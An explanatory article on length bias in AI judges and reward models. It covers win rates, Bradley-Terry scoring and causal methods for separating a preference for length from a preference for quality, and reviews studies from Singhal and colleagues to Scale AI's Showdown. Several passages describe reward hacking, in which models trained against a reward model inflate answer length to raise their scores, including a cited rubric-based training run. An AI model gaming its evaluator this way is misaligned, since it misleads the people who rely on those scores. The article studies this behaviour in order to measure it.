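# Length bias in AI judges and reward models: telling a preference for length from a preference for quality

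## What does it mean to prefer an answer for its length?

An AI evaluator has length bias when an answer's length affects its judgment in a way that the answer's quality does not justify. The evaluator is a language model, a program that reads and produces text, and developers use it to grade other language models' answers because human graders are slow and expensive. Evaluators often favour longer answers, but longer answers also tend to contain more information, so evaluators may be favouring either the length or the added content. The difference matters for both ranking and training models. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that just asking a model for more detail could raise its score on a popular automatic benchmark. A model that learns from an evaluator that scores long answers higher will also tend to write longer ones.

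### Judges, reward models and win rates

A judge is a language model prompted to compare or score answers. In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), the judge receives a question and two candidate answers, and must return a verdict (A, B or tie) with its reasoning. A reward model is a language model trained further, on records of which of two answers people or other models preferred, to give any single answer a score. In the usual design, described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model reads the question and the answer, and an added final layer turns its internal representation at the end of the text into one number, with no explanation. "Evaluator" refers to both judges and reward models where the distinction does not matter.

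One verdict is weak evidence about a model, so benchmarks collect many. AlpacaEval, the benchmark that Dubois and colleagues studied, has 805 instructions. For each one, the tested model and a fixed baseline model both write an answer, and a judge estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of those probabilities, as a percentage. If the judge only picks a winner, the win rate is the share of wins, so 483 wins out of 805 is 60%. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the two models turns a win rate of 60% into 40%. The win rate does not reflect the judge's reasons, so an answer that wins because it is right counts the same as one that wins because it is long.

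A win rate describes one pairing. The Bradley-Terry model puts many competitors on one scale by giving each a strength $s$ and predicting results from the difference in strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

The formula gives two competitors of equal strength a 50% chance each. A one-point lead raises the stronger competitor's chance of winning to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Developers usually train reward models with the same formula, with answers in place of competitors and scores in place of strengths. Training adjusts the network until the answers that won in the records have a high predicted chance of winning. Because the records contain only outcomes, if the winning answers are longer than the losing ones, a score that rises with length is one way to fit the records, whatever people's reasons for choosing those answers.

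### How a reward model shapes other models

In Lambert's description, developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preference data and train a reward model on it. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can also avoid the expense of further training by having the language model write several answers and giving the user the one with the top score. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers often use the result of that check as the reward instead, so reward models matter most for open-ended questions.

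A small premium for length can have a large effect in the last of these steps. Training normally includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard result for the best the trained model can do under that penalty. The probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ becomes proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

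where $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the starting model's probability, $R$ is the score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Take two equally good answers that the starting model writes equally often, and suppose the reward model scores the longer one half a point higher. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the ideal trained model writes the longer answer 2.7 times as often as the shorter. With $\beta$ at 0.1 it does so about 148 times as often. The size of the score matters here as well as the ranking, and Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different trained models. So a premium too small to flip any comparison on a benchmark may still change how a model writes.

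### Three claims under one name

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg and gets an answer of exactly 40 words: "Lower the egg into boiling water and set a timer. Six minutes gives a runny yolk, eight a soft one, eleven a firm one. Then put it in cold water for a minute so it stops cooking and peels easily." Another answer takes 120 words, and an evaluator scores it higher. Someone who calls this length bias could be claiming any of three things.

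The weakest claim is that longer answers score higher on average. Testing it requires only a set of answers with their lengths and scores. The test subtracts the average score of the short answers from that of the long ones. The gap can be large even if length has no effect on the evaluator's scores. If the 120-word answers mostly come from models with more knowledge of cooking, that knowledge is a confounder, because it raises both the word count and the score and so makes them move together. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022), a glossary for health researchers, likewise describes confounding as the result of a common cause that the analysis has not controlled for.

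It is a stronger claim that lengthening an answer raises its score. This needs a counterfactual pair: two versions of one answer that differ only in the attribute under test. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, define the quantity of interest as the average treatment effect,

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))]$$

which is the mean change in score when the short version $Y(0)$ of an answer to question $X$ becomes the long version $Y(1)$ and everything else about it stays fixed. Medical researchers can never see the same patient both with and without a drug. An evaluator, on the other hand, can score both versions of an answer in seconds, so the difficulty lies in writing the second version. A rewrite that aims only at length may also fix a typo or change the tone, and any such off-target change can move the score.

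The most specific claim is that the evaluator uses length as a cue internally, meaning that some quantity inside the network tracks length and the score depends on it. Scores alone cannot establish this, however good the pairs, because a lengthened answer might score higher for repeating more words from the question or sounding more courteous, even if the evaluator doesn't use length itself. The evidence has to come from the network's activations, the numerical values it computes while processing text, and has to include an intervention, because a network can carry information about length that never influences its verdict. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) describes a procedure that finds a direction in a judge's activations that tracks length, removes it, and tests whether the preference for longer answers disappears. A careful version would also check that the judge still works otherwise, since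 damaging the network could also remove the preference.

None of these claims implies the weakest one. An evaluator could use length as a cue and raise an answer's score whenever someone lengthens it, but the long answers in a particular collection could ramble and lose more points for that than they gain for their length.

None of the three is a claim of bias on its own. Such a claim also needs a standard of quality, and published definitions use different ones. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) defines length bias as high scores for long responses regardless of how helpful they are. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) takes the correct choice between two answers as given, and defines length bias as the judge's accuracy when the longer answer is correct minus its accuracy when the shorter one is. A judge that is right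 90% of the time when the longer answer is correct and 60% of the time when the shorter one is would have a length bias of 30 points. Unlike a bare correlation, this measure takes quality into account, but it still compares different questions, and those where the shorter answer is correct may be harder. Lamparth and colleagues more formally define a feature as spurious if it adds no information about true quality once the question and the answer's other features are known. They also warn that length can fail to meet this definition, because it involves several mechanisms at once.

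Leaderboards compare models, so the cause under study is now which model wrote the answer, and the outcome is whether the judge prefers it. If one model wins partly because it writes longer answers, length is a mediator, a variable through which the cause affects the outcome. Dubois and colleagues ask what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. This is a controlled direct effect, the effect of a cause when a mediator is held at a fixed value. Igelström and colleagues note that this effect can depend on the value chosen. For example, two models that must answer the egg question in 40 words might tie, since both can fit in the cooking times, while at 120 words the one that knows about altitude would win.

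### What else changes when an answer gets longer

The discussion above depends on the phrase "everything else the same", which has no single meaning when length changes. A writer who lengthens an answer can keep either its content or its density the same, but not both. The 40-word egg answer contains five usable instructions (start in boiling water, three cooking times, a cold bath), or one for every eight words. A 120-word answer with the same five instructions has one for every 24 words, and it would need fifteen instructions to keep the original density.

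There are at least five ways to add the missing 80 words.

| Extra 80 words | In the egg answer | What changes besides the word count |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same 40 words, pasted in twice more | The answer looks like a mistake |
| Filler | Remarks on how popular eggs are at breakfast | The instructions become harder to find |
| Restatement | Each instruction again in different words | Emphasis, and perhaps clarity |
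| Examples | Six minutes for dipping toast, eleven for sandwiches | The reader learns which time to choose |
| New facts | Large eggs and high altitudes need more time | The answer covers more cases, rightly or wrongly |

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They call length only a surface factor and divide an answer's quality into the amount of information in it, which grows with length, and its desirability, which includes correctness and consistency and does not depend on length. Copying an answer three times makes it longer without adding information. Asking for thorough coverage adds substance, while asking for broad, unrelated details adds words of little use.

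New facts and examples add more than length, so a good evaluator ought to score the answer higher if they are correct and relevant. The other three can reasonably count as length alone, provided that quality means how much the answer helps the reader. Restatement probably fits best, because it keeps the content and still reads like an ordinary answer, though a second wording sometimes helps a reader who missed the point the first time. Repetition and filler are harder to interpret because they make the answer visibly worse. If an evaluator marks the pasted egg answer down, it may still be giving credit for the extra words but taking off more for the pasting. If it marks the answer up, that is strong evidence of length bias, because the longer version adds nothing but words.

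What counts as an unbiased verdict also depends on the standard of quality. Some of Soumik's test pairs match an answer with an expansion that elaborates on it without adding facts, and Soumik treats a tie as the correct verdict on these pairs. Anyone who counts brevity as a merit would say that the shorter answer should win and a tie already favours length. Soumik also concedes that such pairs may mix up the effect of length with the effect of the filler's quality.

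Medical statisticians call this problem multiple versions of a treatment. Goetghebeur, le Cessie and colleagues (2020), in *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, use the example of starting to breastfeed, which covers mothers who stop after a week as well as those who continue for months. The estimated effect on a baby's weight is therefore an average over the mix of durations in the data. Similarly, the estimated effect of making an answer longer depends on how the answers were lengthened. Suppose that an evaluator takes off one point for repetition and adds two for new facts. If a study lengthens half its answers each way, the estimated effect of length will be a gain of half a point, although neither change has that effect. If the study only adds facts, the estimate for the same evaluator will be two points.

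A single pair of answers can also mix length with other differences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its test for verbosity with a question about the health benefits of exercise. The short answer has ten words and names better cardiovascular health, stronger muscles and less stress. The long answer has 41 words. It also recommends at least 30 minutes a day, suggests jogging or cycling, and replaces "reduces stress" with a phrase about cortisol levels. An evaluator that preferred the long answer could be responding to the advice, the technical vocabulary or the 31 extra words.

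## Why does a correlation between length and score not settle the question?

Two evaluators that work in different ways can give identical scores to every answer in a collection. Suppose every short answer has 100 words and makes 2 correct points, and every long answer has 200 words and makes 4. Evaluator A adds 2 to the score for each correct point and ignores length. Evaluator B adds 0.04 for each word and ignores content.

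| Answer | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words, 2 correct points | 4 | 4 |
| 200 words, 4 correct points | 8 | 8 |
| 200 words, 2 correct points | 4 | 8 |

The collection contains only the first two kinds of answer, and A and B agree on both. The correlation between length and score is 1 for each evaluator, although length has no effect on A's scores and determines B's. Their scores differ only on the 200-word answer with 2 correct points, which the collection does not contain.

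Many other evaluators fit the same data. One that adds $a$ per correct point and $b$ per word will match every score in the collection as long as $2a + 100b = 4$. An even mixture of A and B, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.02$, meets this condition. An evaluator with $a = 3$ and $b = -0.02$ also meets it, even though it subtracts marks for every extra word. We therefore can't tell from these data even whether an evaluator rewards or penalizes length.

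In real collections, some long answers make few points. A statistician could use those answers to estimate the effects of length and content separately, but only with a good measure of content. Counting correct points would not be enough if the longer answers were also clearer or better organised, because the analysis would attribute the effect of those qualities to length. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) show in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* that simple estimates of a textual feature's effect can be badly biased in this way, because the same text carries both the feature and everything else that might influence the outcome.

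### Why more data does not help

Reber and colleagues call the gap between the mean scores of long and short answers the naive estimator of length's effect:

$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} R(x_i, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0} R(x_i, y_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of long and short answers. In the example, the estimate is 4 for both A and B, but the true effect of adding 100 words while keeping the content fixed is 0 for A and 4 for B. For the evaluator that penalises words, the true effect is −2.

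As the collection grows, the estimate settles on a value that has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=1]}_{\text{effect of length on the long answers}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=0]}_{\text{gap that would remain at equal length}}$$

The second part is how much the long answers would still outscore the short ones if someone cut the long ones to the same length without losing any content. The two parts are 0 and 4 for A, 4 and 0 for B, and −2 and 6 for the word-penalising evaluator. A million more answers of the same two kinds would leave the estimate at 4 with a smaller margin of error, but they wouldn't show how the 4 splits into its two parts.

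Reber and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a model where they had good reason to expect length to have almost no effect. They took a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative and treated its output as a reward. Then they resampled the reviews so that a growing share of the long ones were positive, keeping the total at 9,374. The naive estimate of length's effect changed substantially, even though the classifier stayed the same.

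### Comparing answers to the same question

One natural fix is to compare only answers to the same question, because some questions call for long answers and an evaluator may score the answers to those questions higher for reasons unrelated to length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in five reward models, using 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval instructions. The correlation between length and reward averaged 0.316 in absolute value when they pooled all the answers, but only 0.10 within each instruction. Much of the pooled correlation therefore probably came from differences between instructions.

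Even for a single question, the longer answer may be the more complete one. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six model configurations answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, then had the same six grade the answers against a rubric, which usually included the official answer. Within a question, the correlation between length and score was 0.60 to 0.74. But writers whose answers were 2.3 times as long as others' earned about the same marks overall, averaging 0.868 and 0.875 of full marks. Lin concludes that longer answers scored higher because they were more complete. That is plausible, especially as the judges were awarding marks for specified content. But the writers may also have differed in the quality of their answers. If the wordier writers made more mistakes, a preference for length could have offset the marks they lost.

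Researchers can also look for cases where the two explanations predict different patterns. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model whose answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer answers met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length was essentially unrelated to whether answers met the criteria that require something to be absent. This fits the explanation that longer answers cover more, although the paper does not claim to have established a cause.

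*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery and undue agreement in Google's Gemini models, makes a similar argument. Across 1,200 responses, the judges tended to give longer ones higher sycophancy scores, with a rank correlation of 0.178 overall and 0.548 within one category of prompt. The audit gives two possible reasons: the judges may reward length, or flattery may take more words. In a category where users seek praise, however, the correlation is −0.163, which the audit attributes to the most flattering responses there being short and effusive. It takes this as evidence against a pure length effect. The negative correlation rules out a judge like B, which responds to length alone, but not a judge that responds to both length and flattery, since the short responses could be flattering enough to outscore the long ones anyway.

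### Comparing answers of similar length

Another approach is to sort answers into narrow bands of length and compare them only within a band. Length barely varies there, so any large difference in score must come from something else. Suppose the 200-word band contains one answer with 2 correct points and another with 4. Evaluator B gives both an 8, but evaluator A gives them 4 and 8, which shows that A responds to something other than length.

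Comparisons within length bands don't show why the 200-word band scores higher than the 100-word band, because comparing the two bands is just the naive estimator again. The method also requires both groups to have answers in the same bands. Even then, the answers may differ in other ways. For instance, a terse model might write 200 words only for hard questions, while a wordy one does so for easy questions.

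The reverse approach is to match answers on quality and let length vary. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, reports that when human annotators call a comparison a tie but the judge picks a winner, the judge chooses the longer answer 68.7% of the time. The rate ranges from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. This is better evidence than a plain correlation, because people have rated the two answers as equal, and a judge with no tendency toward longer or shorter answers would pick the longer one about half the time. But annotators may call a tie even when one answer is slightly better, and the better answer may usually be the longer one.

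### What training for length showed in 2023

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early study of the problem, used length bands to examine how much of the improvement from training against a reward model came with longer answers. The study used Llama-7B, a small open model that developers have long since replaced, so its numbers are weak evidence about current systems.

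The study had three settings. WebGPT contains general questions with human preferences between answers. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, with preferences taken from users' votes. RLCD contains conversations with synthetic preferences, where a model wrote the preferred and dispreferred replies under different instructions, such as an instruction to be unhelpful.

Singhal and colleagues grouped answers from before and after training by length, in bands 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word). They measured how much the average reward rose within each band and averaged those increases, giving more weight to bands with more answers. Dividing that average by the total rise in reward gives the share of the gain that did not depend on answers getting longer.

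| Setting | Average length before and after training (tokens) | Share of reward gain within bands | Share that came with greater length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 and 230 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Stack | 203 and 257 | 53.4% | 46.6% |
| RLCD | 59 and 94 | 27.2% | 72.8% |

In WebGPT and Stack, the answers from before and after training had few length bands in common. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, which kept the WebGPT answers shorter. The share of the reward gain that occurred within length bands was then 15.1% for WebGPT, 56.5% for Stack and 19.1% for RLCD. The researchers suggest that Stack differs partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length before training.

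The calculation doesn't show that length caused 98% of the gain. Suppose that 90% of a model's answers are like the 100-word answer in the example and 10% are like the 200-word one, and that training reverses these proportions. The average score rises from 4.4 to 7.6. Scores within each length band stay the same, so the calculation attributes the whole gain to greater length under both evaluators, even though under A the gain comes entirely from making more correct points.

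Singhal and colleagues then tested the effect of length more directly by discarding the reward model and training on length alone, with a reward that was highest at a chosen target length. For comparison, they also had the starting model write eight answers to each question and kept the longest. The table gives each method's win rate against the starting model.

| Setting | Trained on the reward model | Trained on length alone | Longest of eight answers |
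|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

A reward for length alone thus reproduced most of the gain in WebGPT and all of it in the other two settings. This could indicate a problem with the reward model, its training data or the win rate.

Whatever the reward model had learned beyond length made almost no difference to the win rate. Among eight answers to the same question, its scores had an average correlation with length of 0.72 in WebGPT, 0.55 in Stack and 0.67 in RLCD. But training on length can change content too. In WebGPT, the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest-of-eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%, so extra words alone weren't enough to win. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetition, so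 the model had to become more descriptive to write more. If so, a reward for length can produce answers that an evaluator like A would also prefer.

The training data mildly favoured longer answers. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the recorded preference 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. The reward models seem to have amplified this tendency. They learned little from most examples, and their confident predictions tended to favour the longer answer. Most of their confident mistakes were on pairs where the recorded preference was for the shorter answer. These pairs are more informative than the overall correlation because choosing by length and choosing by the recorded preference give different results.

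Singhal and colleagues also retrained the reward models on data in which longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The correlation with length fell to −0.13 in WebGPT and −0.09 in Stack, but stayed at 0.62 in RLCD. The imbalance in the original data therefore seems to explain most of the correlation in WebGPT and Stack, but something else must sustain it in RLCD. However, the retrained WebGPT model picked the preferred answer only 52.6% of the time, down from 61.5%, so it had also lost most of its ability to judge answers.

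The win rates came from simulated annotators, OpenAI models of the time prompted to choose between two answers. Singhal and colleagues warn that these models may have had a length bias themselves. If they did, both kinds of training would have scored higher for producing longer answers, whether or not the answers were better. The poor results for the longest of eight answers suggest that the annotators did not merely count words, but a weaker preference for length would be consistent with everything in the table.

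### A modest correlation is no more conclusive

In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) report a much weaker link between length and reward for a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They used the model to choose training examples and checked its choices on 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. The correlation between length and reward was 0.31 across all prompts. The model chose the longest candidate in 30.8% of cases, and the chosen answers were on average 7.5% longer than the rejected ones (5,343 characters against 4,969). They conclude that length is not the dominant factor in the model's choices.

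That may well be true, but these figures can't establish it. If reward had no association with length, the longest of five candidates would win about 20% of the time, so 30.8% is roughly one and a half times the chance rate. The excess could come from a preference for length or from longer candidates being better. The correlation of 0.31 also pools different prompts, so some of it may reflect differences between them.

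A correlation also depends on how much the answers happen to vary in length. Suppose an evaluator adds $b$ per word to a score that otherwise has nothing to do with length. If lengths have a standard deviation of $\sigma_L$ and the rest of the score has a standard deviation of $\sigma_Q$, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{b\,\sigma_L}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma_L^2 + \sigma_Q^2}}$$

With $b\,\sigma_L = 1$ and $\sigma_Q = 3$, the correlation is 0.32. If the answers vary three times as much in length, it rises to 0.71, although the evaluator adds the same amount per word. The gap between 0.31 in the 2025 measurement and 0.72 for WebGPT is therefore not, by itself, evidence that newer reward models depend less on length. Yin and colleagues drew all five candidates from one model with mild randomness, which may have kept their lengths similar.

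Length and score can be positively correlated even when making an answer longer lowers its score. Fein and colleagues tested the same Skywork reward model and found a rank correlation of 0.267 between length and reward on RewardBench2, a broad benchmark for reward models. They also had a language model lengthen correct solutions to school maths problems from an average of 171 words to 477. The concise solutions beat wrong answers 75.2% of the time, and the verbose ones 67.7%. The two tests used different material, and the rewriting may have made the solutions worse in other ways. Still, it would have been wrong to infer from the correlation that padding a correct solution would help it.

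The shape of the relationship doesn't settle the question either. Lamparth and colleagues cite a finding that reward rises with length up to roughly 100 tokens and then levels off, and they note that this is what we would see if longer answers stopped adding new information. We would equally see it if the evaluator rewarded length itself, but only up to a limit.

### Changing the text or changing the evaluator

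To tell evaluator A from evaluator B, someone has to write the missing 200-word answer with only 2 correct points. Soumik's expansions are answers of this kind, since they add words but no facts. Soumik also includes pairs in which a program cuts a comprehensive answer to about 40% of its length. Evaluators A and B would both prefer the full version, so these pairs can't distinguish the two evaluators, but they do expose a judge that responds to neither length nor content.

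An experiment can also leave the question open if it changes more than length. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, for concise, default or detailed responses to 406 clinical scenarios. From the concise to the detailed instruction, the median response grew from 505.5 to 1,904.5 characters for DeepSeek and from 823.5 to 2,518.5 for Qwen, and scores rose with length for both. Because this was an experiment, it shows that asking for detail raised the scores. But the instruction changed the content of the responses as well as their length, and the paper attributes the rise to both together. Even an instruction to change only the length can alter other things, which is why Reber and colleagues rewrite each answer twice.

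The alternative is to intervene on the evaluator's activations and leave the text unchanged, so that any change in score must come from the intervention. Fein and colleagues do this by removing the average difference between a reward model's activations on the verbose and the concise maths solutions. However, it is uncertain what the removed component represents, because verbose and concise solutions differ in more than word count.

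## Do people prefer longer answers, and is that a bias?

Developers train many evaluators on human choices, and people often choose the longer answer, so an evaluator that favours length may be reproducing a human preference. Whether that makes it biased depends on why people choose longer answers and whether their choices should be the standard of quality.

### Votes in real conversations

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that ranks models by the votes of people already using them. Users of the company's chat application talk to whichever model they like, and the application occasionally offers a comparison, which they can decline before seeing any answers. If they accept, their current model and a rival answer side by side, with their names hidden. The user picks the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad", then learns which models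 wrote them and continues the conversation. On Chatbot Arena, an older leaderboard also based on users' votes, comparisons typically start without any earlier conversation.

The users' median age is 31, and 88.6% are college-educated. Most prompts are everyday questions, chat or writing requests, and only 12.4% involve coding. About 60% of participants voted in three comparisons or fewer, so the results don't come from a few enthusiasts.

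An answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and an answer 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% of the time. Both percentages describe much the same comparisons, so the remaining 13% were probably ties. If so, the longer answer won about 77% of the comparisons that had a winner.

Hiding the models' names keeps brand loyalty from affecting the vote, but voters can still see how long each answer is. Scale AI also let each model write as much as it normally would, so the longer answers may have been more complete, and the 67% is a correlation like those in the previous section.

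Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, even after Scale AI adjusted for length and formatting. Scale AI suggests that users may subconsciously associate a long wait with a more thorough answer. It also warns that unobserved confounders could explain the apparent preferences for length, formatting and slow loading. One possible confounder is how much a model reasons before it answers. The analysis accounts for each model's overall strength, so the pattern shouldn't arise merely because some slow models are better. But a single model may reason for longer on some questions and answer them better as a result, so users could favour the slower answers without caring about the wait. Versions of Claude with extended reasoning beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts, though not consistently on easy ones.

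Adjusting for length changed the ranking considerably. A model's rank here is one plus the number of other models that clearly beat it, so ties are possible. Newer models have since replaced all of those in the table.

| Model | Rank without adjustment | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for loading time | Adjusted for length, loading time and formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
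| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with extended reasoning | 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 8 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most from the length adjustment. Scale AI concludes that their popularity came partly from a user bias for longer responses. Another possible explanation is that Gemini's extra paragraphs contained what users wanted to know. The adjustment would have removed credit for that too, because it removes the effect of everything that goes along with length.

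### When length is worth having

Choosing the longer answer is often sensible. Someone who asks how to prepare for a first marathon may not know whether their main problem will be training, shoes or food. An answer that covers all three is more likely to include what they need, and they can skip the rest in a few seconds. Someone who asks when the Berlin Wall fell gets no such benefit from four more paragraphs. Most Showdown prompts are conversational, so many of its users probably had reason to want some detail. Still, 1,500 extra words is a lot.

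The preference becomes a shortcut when readers can't judge the content and take length as a sign of effort or knowledge. Bayes' rule shows how much a long explanation ought to change a reader's mind if its length is all they have to go on:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{long})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{long})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{long} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{long} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

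Suppose 55% of a source's answers are right. If right answers come with long explanations twice as often as wrong ones do, a long explanation should raise a reader's confidence in an answer from 55% to 71%. If long explanations are equally common for both, confidence should stay at 55%. Human writers may well give long explanations more often when they are right, because people who know little about a subject tend to run out of things to say. A language model can produce four fluent paragraphs in support of a wrong answer, so inferring that its answer is right from the length of the explanation is much less safe.

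Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether readers make this inference. Participants saw a question and a model's explanation of its answer, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The main experiment on length had 179 participants and used nine types of explanation, combining three lengths with three levels of expressed confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even though the answers were no more accurate.

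The explanations came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which are obsolete, but the finding is about the readers. Most participants lacked the expertise to answer the multiple-choice questions, so they had little to rely on besides the explanation. The experiment doesn't isolate word count, since a longer explanation also contains more reasons, but neither the extra length nor the extra reasons made the answer more likely to be right. If accuracy is the standard of quality, this is a human length bias. The experiment is less direct evidence about preferences, because participants rated their confidence in one answer rather than choosing between two.

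Length can also mislead when the task specifies what an answer should contain. In Lin's study of examination answers, two models wrote at the same high effort setting, one averaging 234 characters per answer and the other 538. The shorter answers scored higher by 0.055 of full marks, so a reader who took length as a sign of quality would have picked the lower-scoring model. The graders were language models using a rubric, so the result does not measure human preferences.

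### Expert readers

Experts can check more of what they read, so they should have less need to use length as a shortcut for judging quality. Studies of expert raters give only indirect evidence on this, because the answers they compared differed in more than length.

In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), experts compared long answers to questions in their own fields. They preferred answers by GPT-3, an early language model, to human-written ones 61.8% of the time. They preferred the model's answers 90% of the time in economics and in law, but preferred the human answers 75.6% of the time in history, where the human answers were longest, at 356 words on average. The study's explanation is that history had the longest and most complex questions, which the model handled badly. A preference for longer answers could have produced the same result.

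The experts also disagreed with one another, and the study argues that neither side was at fault. A long answer has many properties, and experts can reasonably differ over how much each one matters. One historian may want every relevant cause of a war, while another wants only the two that mattered most. An evaluator can't match both, so expert preference doesn't provide a single standard.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, controlled quality more deliberately by prompting one model, Claude Opus 4.6, to complete 30 realistic legal tasks, such as drafting arguments against a brief, at three intended levels of quality. When practising attorneys compared two documents directly, they preferred the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores matched the intended order less often, in 54.2% of cases.

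Experts' overall impressions therefore captured something that the rubrics missed. It could be legal judgment that is hard to write down as a list of criteria. But a prompt that asks for better work can also produce longer work, and if it did here, some of the attorneys' choices may have been responses to length. Agreement between experts wouldn't resolve this, because, as Yang and colleagues point out, raters may agree because they all rely on the same surface feature, one only loosely related to quality.

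### What a model can do with a human preference

Suppose people choose the longer of two equally accurate answers 70% of the time when the question is open-ended, and 50% of the time when it asks for a single fact. Models trained on these choices could respond to length in several ways, so we couldn't tell how a given model responds even from a complete record of human choices.

| | Longer answer chosen, open-ended questions | Longer answer chosen, factual questions |
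|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 50% |
| Model that copies the preference | 70% | 50% |
| Model that exaggerates it | 90% | 50% |
| Model that applies it everywhere | 70% | 70% |

A judge can exaggerate people's preference for longer answers even when its training data has no faults. If people prefer the longer answer 70% of the time, a judge that must pick a winner from length alone will agree with them most often by always picking the longer answer. It will then agree with them 70% of the time, whereas picking the longer answer at random in 70% of cases would give only 58% agreement ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). Maximising agreement therefore turns a moderate human preference into an absolute one. A judge that reports a probability instead of a winner can avoid this by reporting 70%.

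Earlier results show signs of both kinds of distortion. Singhal and colleagues' reward models seem to have exaggerated a mild preference for longer answers in their training data. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* tended to pick the longer answer where people had called a tie, which looks like a preference where people had none.

Judges can also disagree with each other. On Soumik's expanded answers, Llama and two Gemini models favoured the longer version, Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. These judges can't all be matching what people would prefer on those pairs.

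Matching human choices doesn't show that a model uses length, either. The model in the table that copies people's choices might have learned that open-ended questions call for examples, and longer answers usually contain more of them.

### Matching people or ignoring length

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) defines bias as a gap between a judge's confidence and the rate at which people agree with it. The judge sees two answers and gives a probability $f$ that a person would prefer the first. $Y$ is 1 if the person did prefer it and 0 otherwise. The comparisons fall into groups according to whether one answer is shorter than, as long as or longer than the other. Within each group $g$, the definition compares confidence with human choices separately for each band of confidence $I$, such as 80% to 90%, and takes the largest gap:

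$$\text{bias}_g = \max_I \left| \mathbb{E}[\,Y - f \mid \text{group } g,\ f \in I\,] \right|$$

For example, when the first answer is longer and the judge's confidence in it is between 80% and 90%, that confidence might average 85%. If people chose that answer 70% of the time, the gap is 15 percentage points. The gap is measured separately for each confidence band because a judge that is overconfident in some cases and underconfident in others could look accurate on average.

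The alternative standard counts any effect of length at fixed content as bias, whatever people prefer. Under this standard, the average treatment effect that Reber and colleagues define should be zero. The same judge can be biased by one standard and unbiased by the other. Suppose two answers make the same two correct points, one in 100 words and the other in 200, and people choose the longer one in 65% of such pairs.

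| Judge's confidence in the longer answer | Gap from human choices | Effect of length at fixed content |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 points | None |
| 65% | None | 15 points |
| 80% | 15 points | 30 points |

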